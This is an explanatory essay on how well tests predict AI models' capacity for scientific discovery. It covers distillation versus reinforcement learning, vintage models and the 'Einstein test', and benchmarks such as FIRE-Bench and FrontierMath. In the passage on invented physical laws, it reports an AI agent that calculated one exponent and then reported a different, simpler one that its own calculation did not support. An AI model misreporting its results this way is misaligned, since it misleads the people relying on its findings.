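Developers train large language models on trillions of words, far more than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would get through about 44 million words a year, or less than a billion in twenty years. A model may therefore solve a problem because it has learned from thousands of similar ones, and its score may be a weaker predictor than a person's of how well it would handle something unfamiliar. Similarly, a large vocabulary is a sign of intelligence in people, who learn most words from context, but not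 in a printed dictionary, which contains more words than anyone knows.

A model may also have only some of the abilities that usually go together in people. A teenager who can solve olympiad problems can usually remember last week's work and notice when an approach isn't getting anywhere. A model with the same score might do neither reliably. It might also have advantages that the test doesn't measure, such as knowing the literature of every field or trying thousands of approaches at once. The score could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's ability to discover.

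*Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research* warns that results from enrolled students may not apply to rejected applicants. Language models differ from Agarwal and Gaule's contestants far more than these two groups of people differ from each other.

Models that score higher on mathematics tests have also discovered more. Scores rose from one generation of models to the next, and in 2026 the newer models solved famous open problems that earlier ones had not. This is evidence that the scores have some predictive value. But developers were also using more computing power, improving their training methods and letting models work for longer, any of which could have raised both scores and discoveries. The scores would remain a useful guide as long as those improvements continued to help with both, but would become a worse one if developers began to train models specifically for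 the tests.

A better check would compare models released at about the same time with the same computing budget, much as Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants from the same country and year. The tests would have to be hard enough, because once nearly all models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores, like those of admitted students, are too close together to show which will discover more.

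## What it costs a machine to be taught a skill or to find it by trial

Developers can copy a language model exactly, so they can train one copy on a teacher's solutions, have another practise by trial and error, and compare how much computation each uses. The same comparison is impossible with a person, because once someone has been taught something, nobody can see how long they would have taken to find it unaided.

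### Two ways to train the same model

A language model writes one token at a time, giving a probability to every token it might write next. In the simplest kind of distillation, a teacher model writes solutions to many problems, and a student model is trained to predict each token in them. Each token produces a correction, which is small if the student gave that token a probability of 90% and larger if it gave 1%, so a solution of 5,000 tokens provides 5,000 corrections.

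In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and a checker scores the final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that learned to reason this way. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. The procedure then compared each attempt's score with the average for that question.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. The procedure makes every token in the right attempts more likely, including any pointless detours, and every token in the wrong ones less likely, including any good steps. If all 16 attempts fail, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. A model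 that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at each question will fail all 16 on about 85% of questions.

*On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won. It compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. The company recommends a third method, on-policy distillation, which is like having a coach grade each of the beginner's own moves. The student model writes a solution, and the teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token.

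One of its examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave the worst grades to the tokens that began the misleading phrases and didn't penalise the final wrong answer, because it followed naturally from the text before it. A pass-or-fail score would have penalised every token equally.

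### How much a pass or a fail can teach

The more surprising a score is, the more information it carries. If 1% of attempts pass, a pass carries 6.64 bits, while a fail carries only 0.0145 bits because it was almost certain. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Share of attempts that pass | Average bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
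| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit of information per attempt on average. Practice is most informative on problems that the model solves about half the time, whereas a model that passes 99% of the time gets only 0.08 bits per attempt.

A worked solution carries far more information than a pass-or-fail score, though how much more is uncertain. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that a model gets about 3 bits from each token of ordinary text for most of its early training. At that rate, a solution of 5,355 tokens, the average length of those DeepSeek used for distillation, would carry about 16,000 bits. This is probably too high, because a model's solutions are more predictable than ordinary text and much of the information concerns wording.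 But even if only one token in a hundred carried a useful bit, the solution would supply about 54 bits, roughly 660 times as much as a pass-or-fail score when 1% of attempts pass.

Attempts are also long. Ord estimates that each takes 10,000 tokens or more for the reasoning models of the time, and perhaps a million for the longest tasks, yet a model gets less than one bit of information from each attempt. He warns that this is an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that partial credit could raise it.

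Thinking Machines Lab tested a consequence of this estimate in *LoRA Without Regret*. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which supplied at most 320,000 bits. If that is all there is to learn, the model shouldn't need much room to store it. The lab froze the model and trained only a small add-on. Under reinforcement learning, even the smallest add-on, with three million adjustable numbers, did as well as retraining the whole network. With worked examples instead, small add-ons fell behind once there was more data than they could hold.

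### The same model taught and left to practise

DeepSeek compared learning by trial with learning from examples, using two copies of a model from Alibaba with 32 billion adjustable numbers. One copy practised for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts. The other did no practice and instead trained on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's large model R1, passing through them two or three times. Roughly 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek had kept only solutions with correct answers.

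| Test | After trial and error | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school contest mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The taught copy scored higher on every test. Its lead was widest on AIME 2024, at 25.6 percentage points, and narrowest on MATH-500, where the untaught copy already scored above 90%. But the teacher was about twenty times as large as the student, and a small model might never find on its own some methods that a large one can show it. The comparison combines the advantage of being taught with that of having a more capable teacher. It also can't show how many times more resources one approach needs than the other, because the two copies reached different scores.

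Thinking Machines Lab reports two comparisons of the computing used in training. The first uses figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, who started with a model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one specialised processor running for an hour). From the same starting point, on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many.

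The second comparison is cleaner because the teacher did not start out more capable than the student. The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original, so the teacher's only advantage was what it had found by practising. That practice had taken 70 training steps, and the student caught up in fewer than ten. Each step also took less computing because the student could work with shorter attempts and fewer of them, which reduced the total computing by a factor of 50 to 100.

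Learning from worked solutions doesn't always save computing. In the same work, a student model trained on 400,000 of them scored 60% on AIME 2024. The researchers estimated that reaching 70% this way would take about two million solutions and roughly as much computing as reinforcement learning. Grading the student's own attempts got it to 70% with between a ninth and a thirtieth of that computing, depending on whether the computing used to write the solutions is counted. Later gains from reading solutions took much more computing than early ones, perhaps because a finished solution doesn't show students how to recover from their own mistakes.

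*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The student attempts problems without the solution, and the teacher, which is given the solution, grades those attempts token by token. This method outperformed reinforcement learning on contest mathematics and used tokens nearly eight times as efficiently.

The method can also do harm. In tests on five models that already reasoned at length, learning from a teacher that had information the student lacked cut accuracy on contest problems by up to 17% of its previous level. The more of this information the teacher had, the more accuracy fell. A teacher that has the answer has less need to explore alternatives, which polished exposition also leaves out, and a student that copies the teacher may stop exploring them where several approaches are still plausible.

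### Few bits, but useful ones

It is surprising that reinforcement learning works at all when a score carries so little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that the few bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the information in ordinary text concerns things like the choice between two synonyms. The essay says that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though imitation gives a signal at every token.

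In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model with 7.6 billion adjustable numbers and trained an add-on with just 13, which takes up 26 bytes. On a set of school word problems, reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 76% to 91%, while imitating worked solutions raised it to only 83%. Imitation needed an add-on 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts show which features of a solution are associated with success, whereas a model given one worked solution can't tell which parts matter and has to store them all.

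Scoring may explain part of the gain on word problems, because the paper elsewhere gives the untrained model 88% on the same test. But training 13 parameters also raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Retraining all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 gave about two thirds of that improvement.

A change of 208 bits can't contain much mathematics, so the model must already have had nearly all the knowledge it needed from its earlier training on text. Practice made it use that knowledge more reliably. Morris and colleagues also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems before. So the result doesn't show that trial and error is an efficient way to learn a skill from scratch. The 2026 essay also accepts this limit, arguing that reinforcement learning works when the starting model is only a few bits from the goal, and that this is why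 programs that learned from scratch needed enormous amounts of practice.

### Go without human teachers

The best-known example of learning from scratch comes from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first by predicting human experts' moves and then by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and was given only the rules.

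AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict human moves. It played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves. Copying people sped up early progress but limited how well the program could play, because a program trained to reproduce expert moves also reproduces the experts' mistakes.

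Human games had some use as a starting point. AlphaGo Master, which began with them and then used the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, beat top professionals 60–0 online. But AlphaGo Zero, after a longer run of 29 million games with a larger network, beat Master by 89 games to 11. It had rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

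AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search as well as from wins and losses. Before each move, it looked ahead through 1,600 simulations, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network towards the search result, so it received a correction at every move, as in distillation, but without a separate teacher model. The rules of Go made this possible by letting a program simulate any line of play and determine exactly who won, whereas a laboratory scientist has no such simulator for most questions.

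### Counting the cost of the teacher

The ratios of 10 and of 50 to 100 leave out the compute the teacher model used to acquire the skill. DeepSeek puts the development of R1 from an existing base model at 147,000 GPU hours, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour. This includes preparing the worked solutions but not building the base model.

Suppose reinforcement learning takes 100 units of computing and teaching a student takes 2. Training a teacher and one student then takes 102 units, slightly more than training the student directly by reinforcement learning. With a hundred students, the total is 300 units, or 3 per student. DeepSeek used its solutions to teach six smaller models, so an even split of the 147,000 hours would be 24,500 hours per model.

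Teaching therefore saves nothing the first time anyone acquires a skill, but it saves more as the number of learners grows. The same is true of research, where one group does the work of making a discovery and everyone else can read about it. Thinking Machines Lab also makes this comparison, describing reinforcement learning as spending most of its computing on search and distillation as a shortcut to the final strategy that skips the intermediate ones.

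A weaker model can teach a stronger one. In one 2026 experiment, researchers took the change that reinforcement learning had made in a weaker model and used it to guide a stronger one. The stronger model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 48.3% to 58.3% in four hours on eight processors. So a developer can run the trial and error on a small model, where it takes less compute, and transfer the results to a stronger one.

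### Models that share knowledge and models that create it

In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) distinguishes models that share knowledge from models that create it, though he notes that the difference is one of degree. Developers train a knowledge-sharing model on human judgement, so its answers can match human expertise but rarely exceed it. They train a knowledge-creating model on results measured in the world, such as how fast its code runs, so its answers can be better than anything people have produced.

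Using more computing on one problem helps a knowledge-creating model more than a knowledge-sharing one. A single query to a knowledge-sharing model returns roughly what an expert would say, and asking again adds little. With a knowledge-creating model, it may be worth using billions of tokens on one problem if many people can use the solution. Cunningham also expects that companies can sell access to existing knowledge widely but may use new knowledge themselves or license it, because new knowledge is worth most to someone who has it exclusively.

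A knowledge-sharing model makes known results easier to learn, and a knowledge-creating model makes new results easier to find. The training method alone doesn't determine which kind a model is. R1-Zero learned by trial and error, with its answers checked against correct ones, but its mathematics problems came from past contests, so it was rediscovering results people already had. Still, this kind of training removes the limit that comes with copying people, and some models trained with it later solved open mathematical problems.

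### A skill is not a scientific result

All these measurements concern skills, such as solving contest problems, which a model uses repeatedly on new cases. But a scientific result has to be discovered only once, and a model can learn it without any training, since a user can give it the finished proof.

DeepSeek's R1 solved an average of 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, and 90.0% in at least one of 64 attempts. The single-attempt rate matters to someone who wants a reliable assistant, while the 64-attempt rate is closer to what matters for discovery, provided that a checker can pick out the successful attempt.

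The measured ratios also come from skills the model already partly had. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME problems before reinforcement learning began. By Foster and colleagues' bound, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving an open problem on each attempt needs roughly a million attempts. At 512 attempts per step, that is about 2,000 steps, nearly a fifth of R1-Zero's training run. Until the first success, every attempt would score zero, as it would if the problem had no solution.

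## Tests that withhold a discovery from a model

Current language models have learned from thousands of accounts of relativity and evolution, so one that derives either theory may only be repeating its training data. In tests on people, Qin and Simon avoided this problem by removing the labels from Kepler's data. For models, researchers have used three other approaches: training new models on old text, testing models on findings too recent to be in their training data, and making up laws of nature that no text contains. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a current model to answer as though it were 1911 does not reliably remove its later knowledge.

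### The Einstein test

In February 2026, an interviewer at the Indian Institute of Science asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, what would persuade him that a machine had general intelligence, which he defines as all the cognitive abilities of a human. Hassabis suggested training a system on knowledge up to about 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (transcript in IISc's *Fireside Chat*, 2026). He thought that existing systems clearly couldn't do this and that success was a few years away. The idea is now known as the Einstein test.

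A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because the equivalence of gravity and acceleration (1907) and the mathematics Einstein needed (1901) were already in print. A model would still have to connect them and then find the field equations. To test whether a model could also think of the equivalence, the cutoff would have to be about 1906.

A strict version of the test would have five steps:

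1. The makers of the system give a testing team its design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects all the knowledge available before it, leaving out anything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test. The testers make sure it has no other source of knowledge.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts later proved important.
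4. Experts act as research assistants. If the system asks for an experimental result, they supply it, provided that scientists of the period had it or could have obtained it. Otherwise they say that the experiment isn't feasible, and the system can design a different one for them to carry out.
5. The run ends when the system announces an answer or gives up. The experts then check whether the answer is equivalent to the historical one or better.

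The third step is harder than it looks. One suggested task for special relativity, explaining time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks), would give away much of the answer, because time dilation is a consequence of the theory and physicists in 1904 were not trying to explain it.

The fifth step counts a wrong answer as a failure if the system presents it as correct. Einstein would have failed by this standard in 1913, when he published the *Entwurf* equations, two years before he found the correct field equations.

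### Models trained only on old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. The most direct attempt at the Einstein test so far used one. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes how an independent researcher, Michael Hla, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about an accelerating box, usually described as an elevator.

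In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in separate packets of energy. But the model didn't develop the idea, and most of its other answers failed because they imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

Hla did much of the discoverer's work for the model. He supplied the elevator, which Einstein had to think of himself. The page for one version of the model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect. A physicist in 1900 had no list of the few observations that would turn out to matter. The near miss is also weak evidence because someone who knew the right answer picked it out from many poor ones, and a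 physicist in 1900 would have had no reason to prefer it.

Two larger vintage models have so far been tested in other ways. One is Talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. General relativity was already fifteen years old by then, so they suggest testing the model on later work, such as a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

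Their own experiments were more modest. They measured the probability Talkie assigned to descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. It assigned lower probability to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. They also showed Talkie a few programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved a small share of the problems, always with a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the example encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

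Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it mainly on historical events, everyday reasoning and school science, and gave other vintage models the same tests. The table shows how many events from before and after its cutoff each model could describe correctly, and its score on a hard set of school science questions. Most of these questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

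| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Earlier events described | Later events described | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (a modern model) | 2025 | 4 billion | not tested | not tested | 51.6% |

Scores for events after a model's training cutoff should all be zero. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date periodicals. The catalogue often gives the year a series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated before 1913. Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his laws, even though its makers had filtered its training text for anachronisms.

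Later knowledge can also enter when developers teach a vintage model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used a current model, Claude, to grade Talkie's replies, and after this training an earlier version of Talkie wrote in the bulleted style of modern chatbots. Hla's model learned to follow instructions by training on replies written by a modern model. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted only replies whose words came from an old source text, apart from a short list of words such as "the".

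The small leak rates in the table probably understate how much later text is present. TypewriterLM could describe only about a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, a leak rate of 0.6% would mean that its training text covered about 3% of later events. Even one encyclopaedia article on relativity in that text could invalidate an Einstein test.

A success would therefore be open to doubt, and we also learn little from a failure. Hla's model did no better than guessing on school science questions, so its failure to find general relativity is little evidence that language models can't. The questions are in modern English, which puts models trained on old text at some disadvantage. But when Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test in an older style, scores for Hla's model and TypewriterLM rose by only about four percentage points.

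Scarce and badly scanned text is a larger problem than model size, since the modern model in the table is smaller than Talkie and scored much higher. Levine and colleagues found that training on old books transcribed by ordinary scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. More accurate modern transcription software sometimes inserted modern facts. An English collection would also leave out the most important sources, because Einstein wrote his early papers on gravity in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita wrote their article in French.

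Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be far weaker than the models that have solved open problems in mathematics.

### Rediscovering recent findings

Testers can use much stronger models if they choose findings from after the knowledge cutoff. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind 30 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 about the behaviour of language models. The agents also got the datasets and the measure to use, but not the experiment's design or conclusion. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document appears in a long text. The original paper found that accuracy is highest when the document is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the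 middle.

Wang and colleagues broke the agents' conclusions into single claims and compared these with the claims in the paper. The score, F1, combines the share of the agent's claims that were correct with the share of the paper's claims that it found, and has a maximum of 100. The best of four agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7, and the weakest averaged 31.9. Results also varied widely between attempts. On one task, Claude Code's three runs averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, so two runs must have been perfect and one must have scored zero.

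Most errors came from planning the experiment or drawing conclusions from it, rather than from writing code. One of the papers tested whether a patient's race affected a model's medical predictions. The researchers first removed every indication of race from the patients' notes, then added a single race label and varied only that label. All the agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race. None scored above 34.2 on this task, and two scored zero.

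A test like this can penalise an agent for a valid finding that the paper missed. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases and classed between 4.5% and 10.9% of each agent's incorrect claims as plausible alternatives. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or were unrelated to the question.

They also checked whether the agents did better on papers published before their models' knowledge cutoffs, since those papers might have been in the training data. They found no consistent advantage, but the groups were small. GPT-5's average for easy tasks after the cutoff, for example, comes from a single task. The table combines their results for easy, medium and hard tasks, weighting each level by its share of the 30 tasks.

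| Agent | Papers before the cutoff | Papers after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o4-mini | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 41.4 | 34.7 |

The first agent did equally well on both, while the second did almost seven points better on the earlier papers. With so few tasks, this difference could easily be chance, and so could the lack of a difference for o4-mini. Publication date is also an imperfect guide, because later papers may build on ideas already circulating.

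Most of these runs date from August 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. The method still works with newer papers.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues also try to make memory less useful. They restate landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical vocabulary and ask a model to reconstruct the solution. This prevents the model from matching a familiar term to a familiar answer, but the model may still recognise the problem. Somebody who knows the solution also has to write the puzzle, and that person decides what the question is and which details belong in it.

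### A hypothesis that nobody had published

The best-known rediscovery by an AI system was of a result that had not yet been published. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies small pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by exploiting viruses. His group spent years working out how one family of them reaches many different bacterial species. They found that these pieces of DNA build their own protein shells and attach them to tails taken from different viruses. The tail determines which bacteria a virus can enter, so using different tails lets the DNA reach different species.

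In 2025 Penadés asked Google's AI co-scientist the question. The system is a team of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Within two days it returned several suggestions, and the one it ranked first matched his group's finding. He said having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work.

Critics then pointed out that much of the answer was already in print. Penadés's group had reported in a 2023 paper that this family of DNA makes its own shells and takes tails from viruses, and the system had access to that paper. The remaining step was to propose that the tails could come from viruses that infect different species. Penadés agreed that the pieces had been published separately, but credited the system with putting them together.

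Combining published facts is a real part of discovery, since Gick and Holyoak's students had the fortress story in memory and mostly failed to use it. But somebody who asks how the DNA reaches many species, and learns that it travels with stolen tails, has only a few plausible answers to consider. Comparing the system's two days with the group's several years also mixes different tasks, because the group spent much of its time on experiments that established the answer, and the system did none of these. Penadés could recognise the right hypothesis at once because he already had the results. Without them, he would have had to test the suggestions in the laboratory.

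### Worlds with invented laws

Testers can avoid leaks altogether by inventing what the model must discover. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, simulated familiar physical systems with slightly altered laws. In the altered version of gravity, the force falls with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of Newton's 2, so doubling the distance divides the force by about 4.9 instead of 4. An AI agent received tables of observations with neutral column names and had to state the law.

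Chauhan tested whether each proposed law predicted new observations and whether it was the law that had generated the data. Of the 20 trials with altered laws, 8 passed the first test and 5 passed the second. The study was unfinished, with 22 of 60 planned trials graded, and only two of those used the ordinary laws. The agent succeeded in both, but two trials are too few to show that unfamiliar laws were harder for it.

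Answers often did well on one score and badly on the other. For drag, the resistance of air or water to a moving object, all five answers predicted well but only one had the right law. In one run, the agent calculated an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. It then reported the familiar exponent of 1 because that was simpler, and this wrong law still passed the prediction test. For gravity, four of five answers had the right law but only one predicted well, perhaps because small errors build up over many orbits.

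The gravity task shows how much easier it is to revise a theory when the evidence against it is strong. With an exponent of 2.3, the long axis of a nearly circular orbit turns about 70 degrees per circuit, and in one run the agent used this turning to reject Newton's law. Mercury's unexplained turning is only about a tenth of an arcsecond per circuit, more than two million times smaller. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed explaining it by raising Newton's exponent to 2.00000016. Like Hall, an agent that finds the exponent 2.3 has changed Newton's exponent without having to think of curved space, but it had much better evidence.

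Chauhan also describes NewtonBench, another benchmark with altered physical laws. It uses interactive simulators, so an agent can gather its own observations instead of receiving a finished table. The agent therefore has to do more of the search.

A tester who invents a world can still have the wrong answer key. In one of Chauhan's simulations, agents repeatedly found an unintended conserved quantity, one that stays the same as the system changes. Chauhan excluded those trials from his conclusions about the laws.

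Other models can also predict well without finding the underlying law. 张 describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. Chauhan's agent may have done better on gravity because it could run its own calculations and had learned from physics texts what force laws usually look like.

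### What the testers do for the model

The table shows who does each of the discoverer's five tasks in these tests. "Shared" means that the testers or earlier publications supply an important part of the task.

| Test | Choosing the question | Judging that an answer exists | Forming the concepts | Searching | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein test, strict version | Testers | Testers | Model | Model | Shared |
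| Hla's model | Testers | Testers | Shared | Model | Testers |
| FIRE-Bench | Testers | Testers | Testers | Model | Model |
| AInstein | Testers | Testers | Shared | Model | Model |
| AI co-scientist | Penadés | Penadés | Shared | Model | Penadés |
| Chauhan's altered laws | Testers | Testers | Shared | Model | Model |

None of the tests requires the model to choose the question or judge whether it has a solution. A tester could add the second task by including some problems that have no solution and giving credit for identifying them. Choosing the question is harder to test, because a model may pick a good one that has nothing to do with the withheld discovery. Hassabis said that scientific taste, which includes asking the right question, is probably the hardest thing in science and the hardest for machines to imitate.

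### Whether a language model can find new axioms

Zahavy makes the stronger claim that language models will fail the Einstein test however much old text they are given. The argument draws on a diagram in one of Einstein's letters, in which a "jump" leads from experience to axioms (the basic assumptions of a theory) and logic leads from the axioms to testable consequences.

Zahavy considers three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many observations, but Newton's theory fitted nearly all the observations available in 1907, so a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction draws conclusions from axioms, so it can't supply the axioms. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. Einstein did this by imagining how it would feel to fall or to stand in an accelerating box. Zahavy concludes that language models,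 which have only text, are "structurally incapable" of this kind of abduction. He suggests combining them with world models, which simulate a physical environment where an AI can act and see what happens.

Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if it started with Einstein's physical assumptions, and that it might also notice the conflict between Newton's gravity and electromagnetic theory. He thinks it could also find and remove mistaken assumptions, such as the one about weak gravity that misled Einstein in 1912. If so, a model could do much of the work Einstein did from 1912 to 1915, but the jump Zahavy has in mind came earlier, in 1907.

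Zahavy's argument about induction is convincing for a system that learns only from planetary observations. But a language model also learns from what physicists wrote about their theories, including their complaints that two theories didn't fit together. Zahavy considers the related reply that Einstein was looking for a simpler set of theories rather than a simpler summary of data. He answers that the simplicity of general relativity became apparent only afterwards, and that a system looking for simplicity might have preferred to add an unseen planet to Newton's theory. Many astronomers did prefer that, which shows that the step was hard but not that a machine can't take it.

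The argument about physical sensation is weaker. Zahavy accepts that some puzzles AI systems already attempt require abduction, because they give too few examples for induction. The argument therefore depends on these systems lacking imagined physical experience. Einstein may well have needed that experience, but the elevator thought experiment can be described in a few sentences, and a reader can follow the reasoning without having been in free fall. Experiments would have to show whether a system trained on text could come up with such a description. Hla's test can't show this, because Hla gave the model the thought experiment.

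There is some evidence from mathematics, though Zahavy limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences. In May 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced small new abstractions instead of relying on brute force. He added that the advance still combined ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein's leap.

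Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, largely accepts Zahavy's argument but puts more weight on conviction. Einstein was sure that nature was unified, and Michael Faraday's religious belief in this unity helped lead him to the electromagnetic field. Zahavy also suggests that an inventive machine may need strong beliefs about how the world should be. But conviction also kept Kepler attached to his five solids and Einstein to a unified theory he never found. Chauhan's agent made a similar mistake when it chose the simpler law of drag over the one its own calculation supported.

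A fair test of Zahavy's claim would use a model trained on text in several languages from no later than about 1906, with prompts that don't mention elevators. The model would also have to be good enough at physics to derive the later theory when given Einstein's assumptions. If it could do that but never proposed the assumptions itself, the result would support Zahavy's claim.

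## What benchmarks built on known results leave out

A test that withholds one historical discovery takes a lot of work to set up and gives a single pass-or-fail result. Most evidence about the research ability of AI systems comes instead from benchmarks with dozens or hundreds of tasks, nearly all of which somebody has already solved. Scores on some of these benchmarks have risen quickly. How well they measure the ability to make discoveries depends on what the tasks leave for the model to do.

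### From exam questions to research proposals

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that experts wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the most difficult part, has 43 problems. In one run reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved 13% of an earlier version. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as 李 (2026) reported in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. That score matches 40 correct answers out of 41, the number of Tier 4 problems that are not public according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Later that month, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that had defeated every AI system, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6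 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

Other benchmarks are closer to laboratory work. *TruthInsightBench* (2026), which introduces its own benchmark, describes several of them. PaperBench gives agents a published paper to reproduce and marks their work against the original with a detailed scheme. MLE-bench sets engineering tasks in the style of Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. RE-Bench, from the evaluator METR, includes tasks such as making a program run faster. These engineering tasks need not have a known best answer, so an agent could in principle beat every human. But the agent can measure how well its code works as it goes along, so the task is more like a search with feedback at each step than one with no feedback until the answer is found.

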